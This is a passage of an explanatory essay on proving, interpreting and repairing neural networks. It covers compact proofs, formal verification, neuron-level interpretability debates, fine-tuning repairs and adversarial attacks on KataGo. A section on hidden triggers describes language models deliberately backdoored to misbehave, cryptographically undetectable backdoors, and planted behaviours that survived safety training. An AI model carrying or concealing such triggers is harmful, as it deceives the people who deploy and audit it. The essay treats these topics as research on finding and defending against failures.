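The second proof relies on the network's structure. If the network is correct on certain simple inputs made from the numbers in a longer list, it must be correct on the whole list. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof also relies on the finding that attention increases with the size of the number. It is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker, even though the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

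The correction missing from the fourth proof reduces the same error as in the two-sensor alarm. The proof requires the lowest value of a sum of two quantities that depend partly on the same input. Finding the lowest value of each quantity separately may combine two situations that can't occur together. Moving the part that depends on the shared input from one quantity to the other avoids most of this error and doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

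The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out cause more trouble. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and one pattern in the product, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so an explanation based only on this pattern seems nearly complete. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the leftover parts combined in the worst possible way, they calculated an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

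Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's score includes 100 unexplained terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. Proving a smaller limit would require showing why the terms cancel, and there may be no short reason. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens, which would not be guarantees.

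Proving a bound is also a good test of an explanation because it is difficult. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to measure accuracy and simplicity together, since a vague or mistaken explanation will give either a weak bound or a long proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to two earlier teams' conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects. Neither account led to a useful bound. Wu and colleagues' own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, and the proof ran three times faster than trying every input. For the other 55%, either the explanation was incomplete or the proof was too crude.

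One of the circuits in these networks is almost the same as the two-sensor alarm. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the networks represent this as 1 or −1. A pair of neurons like the alarm's then detects whether one of the two rearrangements is even and the other odd. Gradient descent produced this pair, and its two neurons are never on together.

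*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked their description only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The error of such an approximation has a known formula, so they could bound the layer's error without trying all the inputs.

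In each of these studies, people had to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the process, using a tool that describes the activity of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error through the network:

error after layer l ≤ K × error after layer l − 1 + new error

K is a limit on how much a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and the first error is 0.01, the bound on the error after ten more layers is over 10, even if no layer adds a new error. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, the resulting bound on the whole model is too loose to be useful, but researchers can learn something from the bound within a single layer of neurons.

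*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses verifiers to check explanations directly. Researchers often explain part of a language model by training a simpler network to imitate it and then examining that network. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the two can differ when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For GPT-2, the difference was larger in later layers, and they think some of the differences are too large for the explanations to mean much. Extra training aimed at verification reduced the limit by about 90% in the layer they tried. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet track the range of possible inputs through the whole model.

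### Whether proof is a realistic route to safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems may soon be at least as important to safety as critical infrastructure, and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the actions against both. Dalrymple and colleagues believe that systems built this way could remain competitive with systems that have no guarantee.

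A guarantee of this kind doesn't require understanding the network. Suppose the tank's owner adds a hand-written rule that sounds the alarm whenever either reading is above 60, whatever the network outputs. The owner can then easily prove that the alarm will sound if both sensors read 90, and the proof would hold even if a billion-parameter network replaced the two neurons. Engineers can often prove something about the limits placed around a network when they can't prove much about the network itself, which is probably the best reply to people who consider large networks too complex for proofs.

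But the proof covers only the sensor readings, while the owner cares about the temperature of the tank. If both sensors read 30 degrees too low, the tank can reach 85 degrees without breaking the rule. To rule this out, the proof needs a model of how sensors fail, and somebody has to measure and test the sensors to show that the model is correct. For a tank, an engineer could probably do this well enough. For a system that advises millions of people, the model would have to include how they react to advice, and nobody has a theory of that precise enough for a proof. The specification would also have to define harm. If the definition were wrong, the proof would be valid but give false confidence, and the 35 counterexamples on the aircraft networks show that even specialists can write a wrong specification for a simple system.

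Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, criticise formal verification on more practical grounds. They point out that the problem is NP-complete and that verification requires a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret. Their practical limit of a few thousand neurons is out of date, since α,β-CROWN has proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for outsiders, but developers have the weights and could do the proofs themselves.

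Levy and Perl prefer statistical methods, which estimate how often random changes to an input will make a model fail. One such method, RoMA, gave estimates within 1% of the true probabilities on the small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count is possible. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. However, it assumes that the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer follows a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, and this isn't always true. Because it tests random changes, it would also almost never try a trigger phrase that an attacker had chosen.

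The objection that verification is too slow has weakened since 2017, and AI tools that can write a competitive verifier in two months may weaken it further. Faster verifiers will help most where engineers can already state what they want, as they can for aircraft advisories, but they don't make it easier to define a cat or honest advice.

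## Reading the logic out of a neural network

A verifier checks only what somebody has thought to specify, but a person who could read a network's rules might notice a bad one without looking for it, as the doctors noticed the asthma rule. Research that tries to recover such rules is called *mechanistic interpretability*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Listing a network's failures requires the ability to predict its behaviour.

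### How researchers test an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. In the two-sensor alarm, the parts are the neurons. A researcher who doesn't know the alarm's rule might notice that h1 is on whenever x is higher than y, and propose that h1 measures how far x exceeds y. The weights show that h1 adds to the alarm score.

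This account predicts what will happen if a researcher interferes with the network. With readings of 23 and 20, the score is 2 and the alarm sounds. If the researcher forces h1 to zero, the score should fall to −1 and the alarm should stop. With readings of 20 and 23, forcing h1 to zero should change nothing, because only h2 is on. Both predictions are correct.

Without the intervention, the researcher could easily misjudge what a neuron does. Suppose the alarm had another neuron that came on at high temperatures but whose weight to the output was zero. It would look like an overheating detector, but switching it off would never change the output.

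Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the same procedure to a large language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. They found internal activity that represented Texas and traced its effect on the answer in an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of a model influenced which others on one prompt. Replacing the Texas activity with activity representing California changed the answer to Sacramento. So the model had identified the state as a step toward naming the capital, at least for this prompt.

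### Why many researchers stopped reading neurons

The parts in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs were not the model's own neurons. Early researchers had studied neurons directly, by collecting the inputs that made each one respond most strongly and looking for what those inputs had in common. They found that many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things, and called these neurons *polysemantic*. A well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

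The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny Anthropic model that had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. In a smaller, invented example, two neurons whose outputs can be negative represent three concepts:

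cat = (1, 0)

boat = (−0.5, 0.87)

jazz = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the two outputs by the concept's two numbers, adding the results and applying ReLU. If only a cat is present, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the measurements for cat, boat and jazz are 1, 0 and 0. If a cat and a boat are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Cat and boat are then measured at half their proper strength, but this does little harm if they rarely appear together. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that its output is positive for cats and negative for boats and jazz, which looks like an arbitrary mixture.

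A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It converts the activity of a layer, x, into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activity from them. If x̂ is the rebuilt activity and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σfᵢ

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. In the example, a cat feature of strength 1 rebuilds the activity (1, 0) exactly. A cat feature of strength 2 with boat and jazz features of strength 1 each also rebuilds it exactly, because the three patterns cancel when they are equally strong. The penalty is λ in the first case and 4λ in the second, so training favours using the cat feature alone.

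Researchers then read the features instead of the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that by mid-2024 researchers could do this in models with billions of parameters. But the explanation leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model made it predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never switch on and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

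### The claim that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who praised the essay.

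The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the main reason that neurons respond to unrelated things, the smaller versions should have had neurons of that sort instead.

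For language models, Cammarata counted *neuron poles*. A neuron in many current language models multiplies two weighted totals, a and b, after passing the first through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

activation = SiLU(a) × b, where SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e^−a)

If a is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when b is 2 and about −5.7 when b is −2. These positive and negative responses are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different meanings.

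Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers who studied a small model the same year gave the model's median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability.

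The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata followed one neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An auditor who had watched it develop might count one job that had spread, while one who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count also depends on how weak a response the auditor includes. Cammarata calls the figure a rough pointer and warns against relying on it too much.

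A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They tested how many neurons matter at once, how many roles each neuron has, and how well a short description predicts its behaviour.

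To test how many expert neurons matter, researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. To find each neuron's roles, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although some were polysemantic. Tracing these connections gives better evidence of a neuron's roles than a list of similar-looking inputs, because it includes what the network does with the neuron's output.

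AI agents experimented on neurons and described in words what made each one fire. Another model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also helped the agents write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

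Random text is an easy test for a description of what a neuron responds to. The description "American states" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because most random passages mention no state. If a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000, and predictions are 95% accurate both when it fires and when it doesn't, there would be about 50 false predictions of firing for each correct one.

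A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. The predicted values undid 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement could undo after the neuron was switched off. For example, if switching it off raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect replacement could recover 0.08 of that, the predicted values would recover about 0.06. The test covered strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise, so it leaves the weaker ones mostly unexplained.

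Other researchers have also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, and built a tool that traces circuits from neuron to neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can add the same thing to the output for each. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

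### How much of a model the neurons explain

The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the group inneratom-ai, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, but the number rose.

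| Family | Parameters | Neurons per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons involved in processing a single token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. In the largest model, inspecting each of the neurons involved for one second would still take more than three days, so even sparse computation can be too large to read neuron by neuron. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, so short explanations are still possible.

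inneratom-ai also qualified the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons, the shared expert, untouched because it is always on. Once inneratom-ai counted it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss.

Another objection concerns the text used in the tests. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for results on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such results matter for finding failures because a small rise in average loss can hide a complete breakdown on rare inputs. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose zeroing the weak neurons destroys the model's ability to handle one token in a million, raising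 its loss on that token by 10. The average rises by only 0.00001. Losing what those neurons do on rare inputs, such as responding to a hidden trigger, would therefore hardly change the result.

The best-known critics responded in October, before the technical companion appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the views of three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. He also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the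 best models' workings.

Potts's first complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published tests that could have failed. Nanda already had doubts about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, describes their team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems on the way to advanced AI.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% seem to measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the two-sensor alarm, someone could explain 100% of the neurons by correctly labeling h1 "x is higher" and h2 "y is higher". But the same labels fit the version with the flipped sign, which misses every case in which y is too high. The learned logic depends on how the neurons combine as well as on what each one detects. The largest Gemma 3 model keeps 286,000 neurons on a token, which could form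 about 41 billion pairs. Most of these pairs presumably don't matter, but someone still has to identify the ones that do.

Small errors in the labels can also add up. If an explanation depends on 20 neurons and each description has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%. For 100 neurons it is about 0.003%. This is only an illustration, because real explanations can still work with some mistakes, but it shows how the score could be high for single neurons and low for the whole network. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledged that the importance of combinations is still an open question and that the findings are not a full solution.

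### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Researchers need to know that an explanation describes something real before they ask how much it covers. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond, because the analysis tested many tiny regions without correcting for chance results. If researchers run 200 tests and accept any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, they should expect about ten false findings.

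*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in neural network research. In its demonstration, researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of the network's internal measurements still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, could predict this to some extent.

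Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe can still succeed because random weights scramble each word the same way every time. "Awful" and "wonderful" therefore produce different activity, which the probe learns to tell apart. Its success shows that the activity contains information about the review, but not that the network has computed whether the reviewer liked the film.

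The paper collects similar results for other methods. Heat maps that highlight the important parts of a picture can still look reasonable after researchers randomise the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models.

As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would run the same analysis on versions of the network with random weights and check whether the trained network does clearly better. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a trained network that beats all 20 random ones gets a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. The test takes little compute because it requires no retraining.

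Researchers should also state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer, and measure how often it answers them correctly. In the paper's notation, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S(q))]

Here q is a question about the network C, such as "what will the score be if h1 is zero?" The true answer is q(C), the explanation's answer is S(q), D measures the difference between them, and E is the average over the questions of interest.

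By this standard, Goodfire's tests vary in strength. A neuron in an untrained network might respond consistently to certain words, so an agent could perhaps describe it and predict when it fires. But switching off that neuron does no real damage, since an untrained network can't do anything useful. Undoing 73% of the damage is therefore better evidence than predicting firing with 95% accuracy.

Random controls don't help when several explanations of a trained network all fit. Suppose someone gives the two-sensor alarm a copy of each neuron:

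score = h1 + h2 + h1′ + h2′ − 1

With readings of 23 and 20, h1 and h1′ are both 3 and the score is 5. Switching off h1 lowers the score to 2, so the alarm still sounds, and a researcher might conclude that h1 doesn't matter. Switching off h1′ alone gives the same result. But either neuron can sound the alarm without the other, so the explanations "h1 sounds the alarm" and "h1′ sounds the alarm" are equally simple and fit equally well. A researcher would discover this redundancy only by switching off both neurons.

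The paper calls this *overdetermination* and considers it a deeper problem than chance findings. Real networks have backup routes too, so switching off one part can leave the behaviour unchanged because another part compensates. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one. In exhaustive studies of small networks, researchers found many incompatible circuits that were all accurate and as small as possible. The paper recommends richer interventions, such as switching off parts in combination, and reporting every explanation that still fits. Even 20 neurons can be switched off in about a million combinations, so researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations in a large network.

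### Why a correct explanation may leave failures out

Even an explanation that passes all these tests may cover only part of a network's behavior. With modern tools, Pomerleau might have found the neurons in the steering network that responded to grass, traced their effect on the wheel and confirmed it by switching them off. That would have explained the swerve at the bridge, but it would not have shown that the network was otherwise safe. Other neurons might have been responding to the shadows of roadside trees, and a correct account of the grass neurons would not have revealed them.

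The completeness problem is that explaining a failure requires finding only one mechanism that produces it, while ruling it out requires knowing that no mechanism in the network produces it, including any that researchers haven't found. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* says that not knowing why a network behaves as it does makes failures hard to diagnose, fix and rule out. Reading part of a network can help a great deal with diagnosing failures but do little to rule them out.

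Published explanations of neural networks are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the mechanisms they found were only a small fraction of those in the model. The graphs also did not explain how the model chose which earlier words to draw on. Each graph describes a single prompt, much as one path through a decision tree describes a single patient, so the share of prompts explained does not measure the share of the model's rules that has been found.

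Neuron audits come closer to a full inventory because auditors can sample neurons from the whole network. But a network with a million neurons has two million poles, so if auditors don't understand 2% to 4% of them, 40,000 to 80,000 remain unexplained. The compromised tank alarm needed only one extra connection, from the maintenance switch, to stay silent when it should have sounded. Failures may also be concentrated in the unexplained part of the network, because an unusual mechanism that rarely operates is probably harder to describe than a neuron that responds to Colorado.

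Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and could greatly improve their ability to limit the range of possible errors. For the two-sensor alarm, that limit is easy to state because two neurons account for everything it does. For a large network, researchers would have to show that the parts they haven't explained can't combine to cause an error outside the limit. When Gross and colleagues tried to turn explanations of very small transformers into short proofs, the unexplained parts weakened their guarantees.

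A partial explanation may do harm if people treat it as complete. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. For example, a hospital that had seen a clear and correct explanation of how its model recognises pneumonia might reasonably trust the model more, even though the explanation did not show that the model also responds to the metal marker in the corner of the X-ray.

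### Hidden triggers

Reading a network can still reveal things that ordinary tests would miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including some with hidden triggers. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, from before that training, and used the differences to help auditors find the trained behaviour from the weights. Auditors don't have to guess the trigger phrase, but they need a copy of the original model, which outsiders often won't have.

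Neurons were less useful for routine monitoring. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People who want to catch a known kind of harmful text may therefore do better with an ordinary classifier, even if they can't read its logic.

Better tools won't remove every limit on inspection. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain hidden triggers that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the weights. The result concerns deliberately hidden triggers, so researchers may still be able to find accidental failures such as the grass rule. It matters most to people who obtain a model from a developer they don't trust, because inspecting the model can't assure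 them that it has no hidden triggers.

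## Repair by further training

People can try to fix a failure without understanding it. They usually collect inputs the model got wrong, attach the right answers and fine-tune the model on them, which means continuing to train it from its existing weights. Error on the new examples nearly always falls, because gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that lowers it. But many different changes to the weights would lower it equally well. Fine-tuning doesn't show which of the model's rules has changed, how many other inputs the change affects, or whether the fault is gone entirely or only on the new examples.

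### One corrected example and two repaired alarms

The version of the tank alarm with the flipped sign, which misses every case in which the second sensor reads too high, is small enough to show this. Its output depends on three adjustable numbers:

score = a × h1 + c × h2 + b

The three numbers start at a = 1, c = −1 and b = −1. With readings of 20 and 23, h1 is 0, h2 is 3 and the score is −4, so the alarm stays silent although the sensors disagree by 3 degrees. Suppose an engineer trains the three numbers on this one example, with a target score of +1. The loss is (−4 − 1)² = 25. Its slope is −30 with respect to c, −10 with respect to b, and 0 with respect to a, because h1 is 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves c to 0.5 and b to −0.5. The score is now 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, and the loss is zero.

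A second engineer uses the same example but lets training change only b. One step with a multiple of 0.5 moves b to 4. The score is −3 + 4 = 1, and the loss is again zero.

| x | y | Should it sound? | Before | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 20 | 25 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 20.7 | 20 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 20 | 20 | no | no | no | yes |

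The first repair removed the cause of the failure. Since c is now positive, the alarm sounds whenever y exceeds x by more than 1, as it should. But b changed too, so the alarm also sounds when x exceeds y by only 0.5, which is a new fault. The second repair masked the cause, since the network still subtracts h2 and the larger b compensates for this only until y exceeds x by 4 degrees. This repair also added a worse fault, because the alarm now sounds when the sensors agree.

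Retraining can therefore remove the cause of a failure or mask it on the examples used, and it can also add a new fault. Both alarms have zero training loss, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. An engineer can inspect c in the alarm, but in a large network someone has to try other inputs and hope to pick revealing ones, like the readings 20 and 25.

When engineers retrain a model on its failures, they usually mix in ordinary examples to preserve what it already does well. Including readings of 20.7 and 20, with silence as the right answer, would have exposed the first repair's new fault. The mixture protects only the kinds of cases it includes. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models and found that further safety training did not remove them.

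### A Go program that loses to a ring of stones

The board game Go is well suited to studying repairs because the winner is clear and researchers can train a new opponent after each repair to look for remaining weaknesses. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

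In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see the weights.

When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang's team blocked this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. It is easy to prove that the rule removed this failure, because the rule makes passing early impossible.

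When the team trained another attacker against the repaired program, the attacker found a different weakness. It places a small group of stones and induces KataGo to build a large ring around them, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

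The same attacker loses to human amateurs, so it wasn't winning by playing better Go. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

### New attacks after each repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits. It still used a ring but built it slightly differently. Testing the repair only against the original attack would have missed this weakness.

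They also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that only one contained a ring. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two. Retraining had changed those channels in much the same way as removing the ring did. The repair seems to have changed a part of the network that deals with rings without producing a rule that works for all of them.

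Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-written ring positions, which by then included many that players had found online. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

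The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which would fail on groups that form large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a professional-strength Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

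| Defence | Wins by earlier attacks | Wins by a new attack | Defender's visits against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with further positions, to May 2024 | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenders' search settings differ, so the rows don't rank the defences. In each row with both figures, though, the program almost always beat the earlier attacks and then often lost to a new one. Success against the old attack did not predict success against a new one, even when the new attack was a variation on the same idea. The variations involve details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. They are subtle to human players and make the attack no harder for them to answer, because humans apply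 a general rule about when a group can be captured. The retrained networks had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring.

The transformer result is also evidence against the developer's explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents with its own habits and may seldom have to defend a ring. Their explanation is plausible but untested, so the cause of the best-studied failure in Go is still uncertain.

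One new attack, called the "gift" attack, works without a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search. Retraining may have created this weakness, or the weakness may have existed before.

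According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the Go expert also learned to carry out several of the newer attacks by hand. The expert failed more than 20 times before first winning with one of them, so the repairs had made at least some attacks harder for people.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later tested another architecture in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a small network trained on human games. Starting from 24 positions that already contained rings, the original attacker won 24% of its games against the mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. The mixed network resisted the known attack better, but nobody trained a new attacker against it, and Tseng's results show that doing so can change the results substantially.

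### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Retraining can also break cases that used to work. Programmers guard against this in ordinary software by keeping a large set of old tests and rerunning those that involve the changed code. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) points out that this is infeasible for large language-processing networks, because nobody can divide them into separate functions or interpret them. A change to one weight could affect the output for any input, so developers can't narrow down which tests to rerun.

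A higher test score doesn't rule out regressions either, because

new accuracy − old accuracy = share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

An update that fixes 60 cases in 1,000 and breaks 40 raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, the same as an update that fixes 20 and breaks none.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the broken cases *negative flips*. Their negative flip rate is the share of all N test cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one doesn't:

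NFR = (1/N) × number of cases with old answer right and new answer wrong

In one comparison, two copies of an image classifier differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If the differences divide equally, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the pictures and corrects errors on another 5.2%. On a test set of 50,000 pictures, that would be 2,600 new mistakes with no change in accuracy.

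Two copies with equal accuracy could differ on even more pictures. Each copy gets 21.7% of the pictures wrong, so the share that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong would be 21.7% if they never failed on the same picture, and about 17% (0.783 × 0.217) if their mistakes were independent. The measured share is lower because some pictures are hard for both copies.

Someone could eliminate negative flips by keeping the old model, but that would also keep its mistakes. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, tries to preserve only the old model's correct answers. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each example:

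penalty = (α + β × r) × D

D measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's. The value r is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't, so β sets how much more strongly training protects the old model's correct answers. When Yan's team trained a smaller image classifier twice, the second copy had a negative flip rate of 6.44%. Focal distillation cut that rate to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

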